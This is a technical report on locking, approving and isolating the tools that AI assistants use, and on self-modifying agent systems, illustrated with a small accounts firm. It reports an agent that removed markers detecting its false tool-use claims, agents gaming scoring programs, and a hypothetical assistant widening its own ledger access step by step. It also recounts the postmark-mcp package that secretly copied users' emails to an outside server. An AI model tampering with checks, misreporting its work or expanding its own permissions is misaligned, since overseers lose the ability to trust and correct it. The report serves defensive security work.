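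*L3M* has a stricter version for the small tools its agents write. These tools are in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Every Lean program has a *type*, a formal description that software checks against the code. In L3M, a tool's type lists the kinds of effect the tool may have, such as reading files or using the network. If a tool fetches a web page but its type doesn't list network access, the tool fails the check and never runs. The harness rejects some kinds of code before this check, because processing Lean source can itself run code.

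In the paper's example, an agent writes a tool that counts the unfinished tasks noted in a set of files. The list of what the tool can do has one item, reading files. A person can see from this list that the tool can't change a file or send anything, without reading the counting code. If each list took two minutes to read, reading the lists for 1,000 tools would take about 33 hours.

The list of effects doesn't show whether the tool does its job correctly. The firm's ledger_report could add up invoices wrongly and still have an accurate list. A list for send_email would have shown a connection to a second mail server, but reviewers would have missed the lack of a recipient check unless the list also had to name the permitted recipients. The list also doesn't cover the tool description, so the sentence telling the model to include any supporting records would have remained.

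Companies would also have to trust the software that does the checking. The L3M researchers proved some of its properties, but they rely on arguments and tests to show that all the parts together confine a malicious program. Applying the method to existing tools would take time, because somebody would have to rewrite them in Lean or a similarly restricted language.

### Why approving every call is a poor substitute

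A company could have a person approve each call instead of reviewing the tools' source code, but the workload would then grow with use. If its assistants make 10,000 calls a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the approvals take about 28 hours of human attention every day. Reviewing a tool once covers all its later calls, as long as the tool doesn't change.

The person approving a call also can't see the code. If send_email secretly sent a copy of a message to someone else, the request would look the same.

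Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests they saw. Anthropic noticed signs of fatigue within weeks of the product's release. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupted the system more often while it worked. The company considers approval of shell commands unsuitable for people who don't write software, because they can't be expected to understand the commands.

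Anthropic then put the system in a sandbox that lets it read files and change those in its working folder, but blocks the network by default. Approval requests fell by 84%, so a user who previously saw 100 would now see about 16 and could give each one more thought. Nobody approves the other 84 actions individually, so the sandbox has to limit the harm they can do.

AI can take over some of the approvals too. Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code catches about 83% of the actions in which the model goes further than it should, which means that about one in six gets through. In L3M's two-model review of shell commands, the first model, which proposed the command, can defend it, withdraw it or choose a safer tool. The researchers measured this on the Terminal-Bench tasks described earlier:

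- The reviewing model called about two thirds of the commands safe straight away, and about 90% in the end.
- The first model switched to a safer tool for about 6% of the commands and withdrew a further 2%.
- The two models still disagreed on 2.4%, which would have gone to a person.

Shell commands made up about a quarter of all tool calls, so a person would have had to decide on roughly 0.6% of calls. Review added a median of 8.6 seconds per command. It increased model calls by roughly 85%, as mentioned earlier, and tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about 50%. In successful attempts, model calls rose more, from 53 without review to 101 or 107 with it, depending on how the harness settled disagreements.

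The low number of disagreements doesn't show that the reviewing model made good decisions. When the reviewing model objected to a command and the first model defended the command, it changed its verdict to safe about nine times out of ten. The objections may have been mistaken, or the reviewing model may change its verdicts too easily. The researchers did not add harmful commands to find out how many it would approve.

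## Locking an approved tool and handling its updates

A review of send_email covers the tool's later calls only as long as the tool stays the same. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 of a mail tool called postmark-mcp began sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside server, a change its users had not approved. Postmark, an email delivery company, says that somebody with no connection to it published the tool under its name on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The impostor had built up trust over the 15 earlier versions.

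Koi, the security company that found the problem, reports that the impostor had copied Postmark's own public code and added a single line. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the impostor, but this is a guess because nobody knows how many downloads were in use. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, so the tool's good record lasted only about two days, despite covering 15 versions.

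The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding their mail. Users whose software accepted new versions automatically could have received the extra line without deciding to update. Locking the tool at the previous version would have kept the harmless code in place.

### What each measure guarantees

Several measures can help to lock a tool, and they guarantee different things:

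| Measure | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The publisher gave the file this label | The label may later point to a different file |
| Content hash | The file matches, byte for byte, the one somebody hashed | That file may already have been harmful |
| Signature | Whoever controls a particular key issued the file | That person may be malicious, or a thief may have the key |
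| Fixed dependency list | Installation uses the listed versions of other packages | Making a new list can bring in unread versions |
| Read-only storage | A program without permission to change the storage can't alter the file | An administrator can still replace it |
| Reproducible build | Anyone can check that the program came from the published source | The source may contain the flaw |

*Version numbers* are the weakest of these. A project can *pin* a package to one exact version or accept a range. By default, npm uses ranges such as ^1.2.0, which accepts every version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Even an exact label is only as reliable as whoever controls it. Docker (2025), which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, points out that "latest" means whatever is newest. People can also delete a version tag in Git, the standard system for tracking code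 changes, and recreate it to point to other code.

A *content hash* is computed from the file itself, so it doesn't depend on anybody's labels. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. To find a harmful file with the same hash as the approved one, an attacker would have to try roughly 2²⁵⁶ files. An attacker who wrote both files, submitting a harmless one for review and keeping a harmful one for later, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far more than any computer could make.

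The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in check for changed tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the protocol, therefore recommends that the connecting software store hashes of approved tool definitions. The tool's other files need hashes too. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) describes an MCP server that comes with hashes for all 72 of its bundled library files. But a tool can also load code from elsewhere while it runs. In an example from *MCP-38*, a server fetches its main code from an outside address, so the hash of the server's own file would still match after somebody changed that code.

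A publisher creates a *signature* from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that anyone has reviewed it. If the publisher of postmark-mcp had signed every version, the harmful one would have passed the check like the others.

A malicious update can also carry a valid signature when the publisher has done nothing wrong. In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the automated build system of TanStack, a JavaScript project, and took a temporary credential from it. They used the credential to publish 84 malicious package files with valid signed statements of origin. SLSA, a project that sets security levels for building software, analyses the case in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The statements named the correct source repository and build process because the files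 had come from there. A user who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the files.

SLSA attributes the failure to a build system that let one build affect another and let code in a build reach the signing credential. Its third security level forbids both, but npm's built-in statements of origin meet only the second level. A firm that had recorded the hashes of TanStack's earlier files would have rejected the new files even without knowing about the attack.

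*Fixed dependency lists*, usually called lock files, extend pinning to the packages that a tool relies on, and to the packages that those rely on. Pinning only the direct dependencies can backfire. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm projects and counted how many packages in each project could still change automatically. In their fitted model, pinning the direct dependencies multiplies this count by roughly

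exp(−0.519 + 0.084 ln N),

where N is the total number of packages the project depends on. With 50 packages, pinning reduces the count by about 17%. With 2,000, it increases the count by about 13%. The paper puts the break-even point at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample were at least that large.

The increase occurs because npm, where possible, installs one copy of a package for everything that needs it. If a pinned version doesn't suit the project's other packages, npm installs a second copy, which can bring in more unpinned packages. A lock file avoids this by recording every version in the project, but it works only for the finished application, because a package's author can't pass a lock file on to its users. When developers generate a new lock file, npm again picks the newest versions that the ranges allow.

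*Reproducible builds* let outsiders check that a supplied program matches its source code. The developer would have needed to do this if send_email had come in compiled form. SLSA describes *rebuilders*, independent groups that build the same source on their own computers. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would have produced different files from the malicious ones, exposing the attack. Rebuilding wouldn't have exposed postmark-mcp if its harmful line was in the source, because every rebuild would have included that line.

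### A hash check on send_email

The firm's harness can check send_email each time it starts the tool:

```python
def load_tool(path, approved_hash):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        code = f.read()
    if sha256(code).hexdigest() != approved_hash:
        raise ToolChanged(path)
    return start_tool(code)
```

The function reads the file once, then checks and runs those same bytes. If it reopened the file to run it after the check, someone could swap the file in between. Keeping the file in read-only storage helps prevent such a swap and also prevents accidental edits.

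Suppose the package's author releases version 1.5, which handles long subject lines better but also adds a hidden recipient to every email. An automatic updater on the firm's server replaces the old file. The next time the harness starts send_email, the hashes don't match, so it blocks the tool, and the assistant can't send email until someone investigates. The developer's recipient check would not have protected the firm, because version 1.5 doesn't contain it, and even if it did, the check covers only the address the model supplies.

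A publisher's signature would not verify her approved copy, because she edited the file and the signature covers only the original. Her own hash works because she computed it after editing the file.

One hash covers both the code and the description, which are in the same file. She adds another for the separate settings file, because anyone who changed the mail server's address there could divert every message while the code's hash still matched. A fixed hash won't work for the supplier records, which change whenever the bookkeeper adds a supplier, so the firm has to control who can edit that file. She also fixes the version of Python, which includes the mail library.

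None of this helps if she approves the update without reading it. The harness would replace the old hash with the new one and then ensure that the assistant ran exactly the harmful version. A message that reads only "send_email has changed, accept?" makes this mistake likely, especially since people readily approve routine requests. The approval screen should show the difference between the approved file and the new one. For postmark-mcp, Koi says the hidden copy was the only change in version 1.0.16, so a reviewer who had read the previous version would have had one new line to read. A larger update would have given the impostor more places to hide that line.

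### How L3M approves a build file

*L3M* uses a similar check for build files called *Makefiles*. An agent may edit a Makefile but can't approve its own edit. The process, which the paper calls *blessing*, works as follows:

1. A person reads the Makefile and runs an approval command that only a person can run.
2. The command computes hashes of the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts that its commands call.
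3. It stores the hashes where no agent's session can write.
4. Whenever an agent asks to run the Makefile, the harness compares the current files with the stored hashes.
5. If they all match, the harness runs the Makefile without asking for approval again. It accepts no inputs from the model.
6. If anyone has edited any of the files, the harness refuses until a person approves the new version.

The hashes need to cover the scripts as well as the Makefile. A Makefile might only run a script called test.sh, and an agent could then change everything the build does by editing that script. The hashes still don't cover all the code that runs. The L3M researchers warn that compiling a program can itself run code, so the build also needs a sandbox. If the Makefile runs a project's tests and an agent wrote them, a person has approved the command to run the tests but not necessarily their code.

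An approved Makefile is more predictable than send_email because it accepts no input from the model, whereas send_email needs a recipient and a message to be useful.

The L3M researchers compare their approach to *W^X* ("write xor execute"), a rule that each block of computer memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once. Some attacks use a bug to write instructions into memory meant for data, and then make the computer run them. OpenBSD's *W^X*, a set of slides on that operating system's defences, explains that many bugs are exploitable because some memory is both writable and executable.

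L3M applies the same idea to permissions. Whoever writes a file can't run it until somebody else has approved those exact bytes, and whoever runs it can't change it. In one design, one agent builds a program and hands it to a second, which receives the program's hash, runs the program from read-only storage and can write only to a new output folder. Malicious instructions might cause the first agent to build a harmful program, but it has no permission to run one, and they can't make the second agent change the program it runs.

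The comparison also suggests a weakness. In *Synthetic Memory Protections*, Theo de Raadt says that attackers who could no longer run their own instructions began combining pieces of code already in memory. Similarly, an assistant that can't add new tools can still combine approved ones in harmful ways.

### Docker's catalogue and AWS's registry

Docker runs a catalogue of MCP servers. For each local server that Docker builds, the catalogue records a *commit hash*, which identifies one exact revision of the source code. Automatic checks reject any entry without one. Every night, a program looks for newer revisions and opens a separate update request for each changed server, so maintainers don't have to edit the entries by hand.

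Two AI systems, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, then review the changes. The code could contain instructions meant to mislead them, so Docker treats the reviewers as untrusted too. They work on a read-only copy, have no direct internet access and never receive passwords or access keys. The surrounding software keeps only a report and a list of labels from their output. A critical finding blocks the update, while a less serious one produces a warning or lets the update through. By December 2025, the reviewers had found logic errors that affected security but nothing malicious.

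At that time, Docker's staff still read the reports, but the company planned to eventually approve most updates automatically. Automatically approved updates would not meet the first rule, even with exact commit hashes.

To stay on the version it reviewed, a firm that uses the catalogue also has to record the hash of the build it approved. Docker's commit hash determines which source code goes into a build, but a customer who always runs the build labelled "latest" gets a new one whenever Docker accepts an update.

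In *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that each entry in an internal list of tools include the approved version, the permissions the tool needs, the sensitivity of the data it handles, the date of its security review and an expiry date. Software should block tools that aren't on the list and remove those whose review has expired. The advice is built around AWS's own products, but a small firm could keep the same fields in a file that its harness reads.

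AWS warns against keeping the list of approved tools only as a document, because agents can then call tools that aren't on it. Its *Secure agent tool usage* ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. A shared list that depends on reviewers' discipline is at the second level, and automatic removal of expired tools is at the fifth.

For programming assistants, AWS describes a central list of servers that each user's software reads at start-up and then typically every 24 hours. If somebody removes a server from the list, the software shuts down the installed copy. This would have helped companies that had installed postmark-mcp, because deleting it from npm did not stop the copies already running. But a tool could keep leaking email for a day before the software next reads the list, so an administrator needs a way to make every computer read it immediately.

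### Known flaws in a locked tool

Locking blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If the developer of send_email publishes a fix for a flaw, the firm keeps the flawed version until a person approves the new one. Attackers may also learn where to look from the announcement of the fix.

He and colleagues estimated this drawback in the same simulation. Pinning direct dependencies raised their measure of exposure to known vulnerabilities from an average of 2.13 per project to 2.70, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. These figures assume that nobody updates a pinned package by hand during the year, so they reflect locking software and then neglecting it. The typical project had no known vulnerabilities with or without pinning, so a minority with many of them raised the averages.

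The accounts firm should do better than this, since it has five tools with few dependencies and someone responsible for them. A company with a thousand tools would need the reviewing hours estimated earlier. Without them, its locked tools will gradually become less safe. The firm can't choose to keep the old version of a tool that runs on someone else's server.

Some organisations might prefer to install updates automatically after a delay, in the hope that someone else will find any malicious code first. With postmark-mcp, a two-week delay might have been just enough, because ThaiCERT's notice about Koi's discovery appeared on 1 October. But He et al. cite an earlier study in which it took an average of 209 days to report malicious packages and take them down. A delay also holds back urgent repairs, so it has much of the disadvantage of locking without the benefit of a review.

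### A procedure for updates

For a routine update to send_email, the developer could follow these steps:

1. Download the new version to a folder that the harness doesn't run tools from.
2. Compare it with the approved version, including the description, installation script and dependencies.
3. Copy the changes she wants into the firm's edited version, keeping the recipient check.
4. Repeat the tests from the original review and add one for each change.
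5. Record the new hashes, the reasons for the update and an expiry date.
6. Make the new hash the only active one, and keep the old file in case she needs it.

Urgent repairs need a faster procedure. Suppose someone discovers a flaw in Python's mail library that lets a line break in an email's subject add extra recipients. The developer immediately takes send_email off the approved list and restarts the harness so that the change takes effect. The assistant can still draft messages, which the bookkeeper checks and sends himself.

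She then checks whether the flaw affects the firm's version, and it does. A flaw in the formatting library would not have, because she had removed that library. A new release of Python might contain hundreds of unrelated changes, so she instead adds two lines to send_email that reject any subject containing a line break. A colleague reads the new lines, and the two of them test the tool together. She approves the new hash for one week only, and uses that week to install the repaired version of Python and test all five tools with it.

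She should also check whether anyone used the flaw before the repair. The tool's log records only the address the model supplied, so she needs the mail server's records to find any other addresses. Postmark similarly told users of the fake package to check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

A company can easily take an email tool offline if its staff can send emails themselves for a day. A company that can't stop using the tool may have to choose between keeping a known flaw and installing a fix that nobody has fully read. In the meantime, it could reduce the tool's access, for instance by letting it email only a few recipients, and have someone read at least the changes that fix the flaw.

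*Expiry dates* prompt a review of tools that nobody has thought about for a while. The firm might approve send_email for six months and read_file for a year, because read_file can do less harm. Once an approval expires, the harness refuses to run the tool. To renew it, the developer checks for newly reported flaws in the tool and in Python, and considers whether the assistant still needs the tool. A reminder a month before expiry makes her less likely to skip these checks because the bookkeeper is waiting to send an invoice.

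*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version when an update causes problems. This can be dangerous because the earlier version may have a flaw that the update repaired. *MCP-38* describes attackers who force a system back to a vulnerable version. If the harness accepted every hash the developer had ever approved, anyone able to replace the file could restore the version of send_email that allowed line breaks, and the check would pass. The developer should therefore mark old hashes on the list as retired and record why, and the harness should refuse them. If she wants to restore an old version, she first reads why she retired it, then checks that it works with the current settings and approves it again with a short expiry date. If every earlier version has a serious flaw, send_email stays off the list until she has repaired one.

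## Keeping the system from changing its own tools, permissions and memory

The developer can replace send_email by following her update procedure, but the firm must ensure that the assistant can't replace it too. The hash check isn't enough, because a program that could edit both the tool and the list of approved hashes could make any altered tool pass. For each file that affects what the assistant can do, the firm has to decide who may write to it and enforce that decision with something other than an instruction to the model.

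### Who may write each part

For the accounts assistant, the division could look like this:

| Part | Who may change it | What enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code, descriptions and settings | The developer | The tools run under a computer account that can read these files but not write them |
| Approved list, hashes and permissions | The developer, with a colleague's agreement | Only an administrator's account can write to their folder |
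| Supplier records | The bookkeeper | He has his own login, and send_email can only read them |
| Harness and its tests | The developer | The harness starts from a read-only copy |
| Logs | Nobody, though the harness and send_email can add lines | The storage accepts new lines but no edits |
| Stored notes | The bookkeeper | The harness saves the assistant's suggestions in a separate file that it doesn't load |

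The supplier records look like ordinary data, but they determine who can receive email, so they need the same protection as a permission.

These restrictions matter if a tool has a flaw, even though none of the five tools is supposed to edit any of these files. Suppose a malformed web page triggers a bug in fetch_page that lets an attacker run code on the firm's server. That code can do whatever the tool's account can do. The attacker can therefore add a tool to the approved list if the account can write to it, but needs a second flaw if the account can only read it.

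The restrictions have to cover folders as well as files. On Unix-like systems, a program with write access to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and replace it with another of the same name.

*L3M* similarly divides an agent's files by who may write them. A person, or the agent that created it, writes its permissions. Only the harness writes the record of its sessions, and returning to an earlier point in a session adds to that record without deleting anything. The agent writes its own work, preferences and tools, but it can't open the folder where the harness keeps a copy of its permissions. These protections depend on the operator withholding L3M's broadest permission, which gives an agent a shell outside any sandbox. An agent with that shell could rewrite its own permissions in a single command, and only the review of that command could stop it.

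### Three small changes that add up

The firm could let the assistant make minor edits and forbid only serious ones. The sequence from Gertler and colleagues, in which a system edits a test, widens a tool's access and then removes an approval step, shows why this is difficult. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to mark invoices as paid, and the assistant can edit its own files:

1. It removes a line from the test that fails if query_ledger can change an entry, and explains that the test is out of date.
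2. It switches query_ledger to a database login that can write. All the tests pass.
3. It turns off the step in which the bookkeeper confirms each change to the ledger, and explains that he has confirmed the last thirty.

A reviewer has to compare the final version with the one before the first edit to notice that the assistant has gone from reading the ledger to changing it without asking anyone. Reviewing the second or third change alone won't show this, because after the second the tests pass and the bookkeeper still has to confirm each entry, and the third is made to a tool that could already write.

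Reviewers should therefore compare each proposed version with the last one that a person fully reviewed, not with the version from an hour earlier. They can also list what the assistant can read, change, send and run before and after the change, as the firm did in its inventory. A person should decide on any change that adds to that list or removes a check, even if it is only one line long.

Tests need special protection because people rely on them to judge later changes. The L3M researchers describe an extreme case, in which their harness comes with mathematical proofs of some of its properties. An edit that breaks one of these properties won't compile, but an edit can still get through by weakening the statement of the property. They conclude that whoever optimises the harness, including an AI agent, shouldn't also control the specification or the tests.

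### Systems that may rewrite part of themselves

Some researchers allow self-modification and protect only a core. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a programming agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends it so that the system can also edit the procedure it uses to propose edits. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) can rewrite its prompts, tools and memory if the changes pass a series of checks. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent edit its harness during a task.

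| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | How the system judges a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | The step that turns past results into instructions for the next edit | Scores on programming tasks |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the part that proposes edits | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on | Scores on tasks in several fields |
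| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure that proposes edits | Scoring programs, hidden test data, version archive, spending limits and the checks on changes | Four checks, listed below |
| Exo | Tools, prompts, memory and the code that calls the model | Task history, stored credentials, sandbox controls and the check on new versions | By default, whether the new code builds |

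The Darwin Gödel Machine showed that this approach can improve performance. Zhang and colleagues reported that its score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. They also reported that it tampered with a check when they tried to stop it from claiming to have run tools that it hadn't run. One version removed the markers that their software used to detect these false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone, and received a perfect score.

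In Hyperagents, the system can't edit the tests and never sees the final evaluation tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that it could still game the training tasks. They ran the code it wrote in containers with time limits and no general internet access, and logged every edit. Later systems may be able to change parts that are fixed in this one, because the researchers have already tried letting the system change the rule for choosing which version to build on, and they see this as a promising direction.

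Anyone who can tamper with the test tasks can influence which edits a system keeps, so the tasks need as much protection as the code.

#### The Infinity Machine's checks

Ganesan's rule for dividing the system is that the agent may change anything except what would let it change its own grade. The protected core applies these checks to each edit:

1. The edit changes at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and leaves every core file identical byte for byte.
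2. Scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held back, don't fall by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the core holds the edit for a person to review.

An unusually large gain can be a warning sign, because the system may have raised its score without getting better at the task. Ganesan saw agents game lenient scoring programs four times during work on research problems, usually within a single round. In another run, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake.

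The checks on self-modification have rarely been used so far. The system tried once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the core rejected the playbook because of its cost. Ganesan's own changes to the harness were decisive for several of the research results.

These limits also judge each change separately, so small losses can add up. If each accepted version becomes the standard for the next, ten edits that each lower the score by 0.02 would lower it by 0.2 without failing the second check. Five edits that each raise the cost by half would make the system about 7.6 times as expensive. None of the four checks measures how much a new tool can access, so the sandbox has to limit that.

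#### What Exo's guardian checks

Exo's protected part has about 20,000 lines of code, while the editable part starts with about 1,000. When the agent proposes a new version of the editable part, a separate program called the *guardian* checks it. If the new version passes, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, the current version stays in use.

Krentsel and colleagues prove that edits can't erase the system's history. The protected part can add records but never delete or overwrite them, so no sequence of operations can remove one, whatever code the agent writes. Similarly, if the guardian accepts only code with a given property, every version will have that property when the guardian installs it.

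By default, the system checks only that the code builds, so a version that emailed the ledger to a stranger would pass. The agent could also install a version that builds and then hangs, and something outside the agent would have to stop it. The system can return to earlier code, but doing so doesn't undo an email that has already been sent.

The proof also assumes that every operation on protected records goes through the protected part. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that their development setup leaves too much of the system writable to guarantee this. They suggest future guardians could test a new version in a copy of the environment, or show it to a person before installing it. With a human reviewer, Exo would come much closer to the second rule, although the agent would still write the changes.

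### New tools without new authority

The other designs mainly judge whether a new version works. L3M instead limits what a new tool can access, whether or not it works. The researchers call the small Lean tools that its agents write *sealed programs*. Suppose an agent wants a tool that reads a folder of exported ledger entries and calculates how late the firm usually pays each supplier:

1. The agent writes the program in its own folder. It can't use the program until the harness next starts.
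2. The harness checks the program's form. The file has to be a single expression, without constructs that could run code while the harness is still processing it. The program can't use functions marked as unsafe or create capability tokens, the objects that carry an agent's permissions.
3. The harness checks the declared permissions. The program has to list the kinds of access it uses, from eleven that L3M makes available to such programs. This one lists only reading files, and its code can use nothing else.
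4. The harness compares the list with the agent's own tokens, and offers the tool to the model only if the tokens cover everything on the list.
5. When the tool runs, the harness gives it those tokens and no others.

If the agent may read only one folder, the tool may read only that folder. A sealed program can't run a shell or call the model directly. It can start other agents, but only with permissions that its author could have given them.

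This arrangement doesn't follow the first rule, because it relies on the list of permissions and doesn't require anyone to read a new tool before the agent uses it. A new tool can also do in one call what previously took hundreds, so someone monitoring the number of calls might miss a large transfer of data.

#### What the researchers proved

*L3M* distinguishes between results that have a proof and claims that rest on arguments or tests. The proved results include the following:

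- A program that passes the check on its form contains none of the forbidden constructs.
- Every function that an admitted program names directly is one that the harness allows.
- No agent can grant permissions to itself.
- When an agent creates another, the new agent's permissions don't exceed those of its creator.

The researchers haven't proved that these checks together confine a malicious program. They rely on tests and on an argument that depends on the Lean compiler, the code behind the permitted functions, and a separate check that rejects code that tries to forge a token. They also haven't proved that a malicious file can't affect the computer while the harness is loading it, so an operator might load new programs in a sandbox first.

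The researchers also show that an agent's permissions can exceed those recorded for the first agent in its family tree. This is because an agent may use the work branches of the agent that created it, and the creator's recorded permissions don't list those branches. They proved a weaker limit that allows for this, but it no longer applies once a person has given an agent wider permissions.

### What models do with self-made tools

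L3M limits the harm that a badly written tool can do, and experiments suggest that models write many such tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested eight models on 25 cases, each based on a different kind of security flaw. Each case had two tasks. In the first, the model had a harmless job, such as extracting the files from an archive, and could save a tool for later. The second task was similar but had a hidden danger, such as a file path in the archive designed to overwrite a system file.

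Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the model had handled the second task safely. If not, Gemini decided whether the saved tool was flawed or the model had used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

| Model | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
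| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |

The average was 65.5%. The figure of over 76% in the paper's introduction is the rate for the worst model. Each case counts for four percentage points, so most of the differences between models amount to a few cases. The researchers chose each case to provoke a particular flaw, so the rate for everyday tools is probably lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got the best result, also judged its own output.

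In nearly half of the failures, the tool was sound but the model used it wrongly, so reviewing the tool's code wouldn't have prevented them. In a separate example, a model wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. The model later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify a patient.

#### Adopting other people's code

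A system can also extend itself with code from the internet. Shao and colleagues tested this by hiding malicious code in eight popular projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, which produced 371 malicious samples. They gave each sample to a model as text and asked it to turn the project into a tool, with refusal as the safe response.

| Model | Samples refused |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.28% |
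| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27% |

A refusal rate of 0.27% is one sample out of 371. The best model refused 27, so it would have adopted the other 344. When the researchers told the models to assess each project's safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.5%. The models could evidently recognise many of the dangers but hadn't looked for them. In the experiments with human reviewers, people also found far more flaws when told to look for them.

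Even with the instruction, the two models accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool before the system saves it, then having a second model check the tool's safety each time the system uses it for a new purpose. They haven't tested this procedure, and it wouldn't satisfy the first rule because no person would read the code.

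### Changes that leave the tools intact

A system can change its behaviour considerably without editing any tool. Shao and colleagues studied a programming agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that writes down strategies from its past tasks and reads them before new ones. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

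The researchers then tested how notes about past success affect decisions. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and the ratings they received. In one medical case, the notes showed that reassuring patients had earned good ratings, so the model told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The rate of unsafe responses averaged 71.8% across seven models with the notes and was zero without them. The researchers wrote the notes to be misleading, so the result shows how much damage notes can do but not how often this happens.

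The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved consistently for about 50 rounds. It then gave a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The accounts assistant might save a similar note that suppliers respond well to promises of early payment. It could then start making promises the firm can't keep, using a send_email tool that works exactly as approved.

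Telling the model to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decision helped somewhat. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both results were still worse than with no notes. The firm should therefore control what goes into the notes as well as tell the model how to read them.

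The simplest option is to start every session without notes. Under the firm's table, the assistant can instead suggest a note, which has no effect until the bookkeeper approves it. He can reasonably approve a note about a supplier's preferred greeting. Bank details shouldn't be in the notes, since the firm needs to confirm them with the supplier. An expiry date on each note would help keep outdated preferences from staying in use.

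*L3M* is more permissive and lets an agent edit its own copy of the instructions it reads at the start of each session, although these edits can't increase its permissions. Only a person can publish changes to the original, because other agents may share it.

#### Reorganising the work

Changing how a harness organises its work can also make a system less safe. Shao and colleagues let a program optimise the sequence of steps that a model follows to write code. The program settled on a harmless-looking arrangement in which the model makes three attempts and then combines them into an answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step selected for detail, so it often chose the most harmful of the three attempts. A reviewer who read the new steps would probably have approved them, so the firm should repeat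 its safety tests after any change to the harness, even one that adds no access.

#### Scripts and notes together

An interpreter such as run_script lets the assistant use its stored notes to keep new tools. Even if the sandbox deletes every file after each run, the assistant could copy a useful script into its notes and run it again the next month, which would give it a tool that is on no approved list. The firm avoided this by replacing run_script with ledger_report. A firm that keeps an interpreter can reject notes that contain code, but the model might write the same script again from a plain description, so the firm would still depend on the sandbox.

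### What a full ban costs

A full ban on self-editing gives up savings of money and time in some kinds of work. Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo with an identical system that couldn't edit itself. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across nine applications, both systems completed 96.9% of the final tasks. Exo's model cost was $0.141 per task, compared with $0.359 for the other system. On a benchmark of faults in running services, self-editing reduced the median time to diagnose a fault from 81 seconds to 53.

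Self-editing helps less when the work doesn't repeat. On a series of different quests in an online game, Exo cost $0.28 per quest point, while two ordinary programming assistants cost $0.24 and $0.21. On AppWorld with a weaker model, GPT-5 mini, the system made few edits and didn't reuse the tools it created. L3M solved only one more task out of 37 with agent-written tools.

Hyperagents also shows how much people can achieve by designing a system themselves. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the self-modifying system scored 0.710 and a fixed system designed by people scored 0.630. On a robot-training task, they scored 0.372 and 0.348. When the researchers stopped the self-modifying system from editing the part that proposes edits, it scored 0.0 on the paper task and 0.213 on the robot task. Banning such edits would therefore reduce performance a great deal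 if nobody improved the system by hand, but much less if somebody did. The score of zero exaggerates the difference, since the starting version got no credit on the paper task simply because its answers were in the wrong format.

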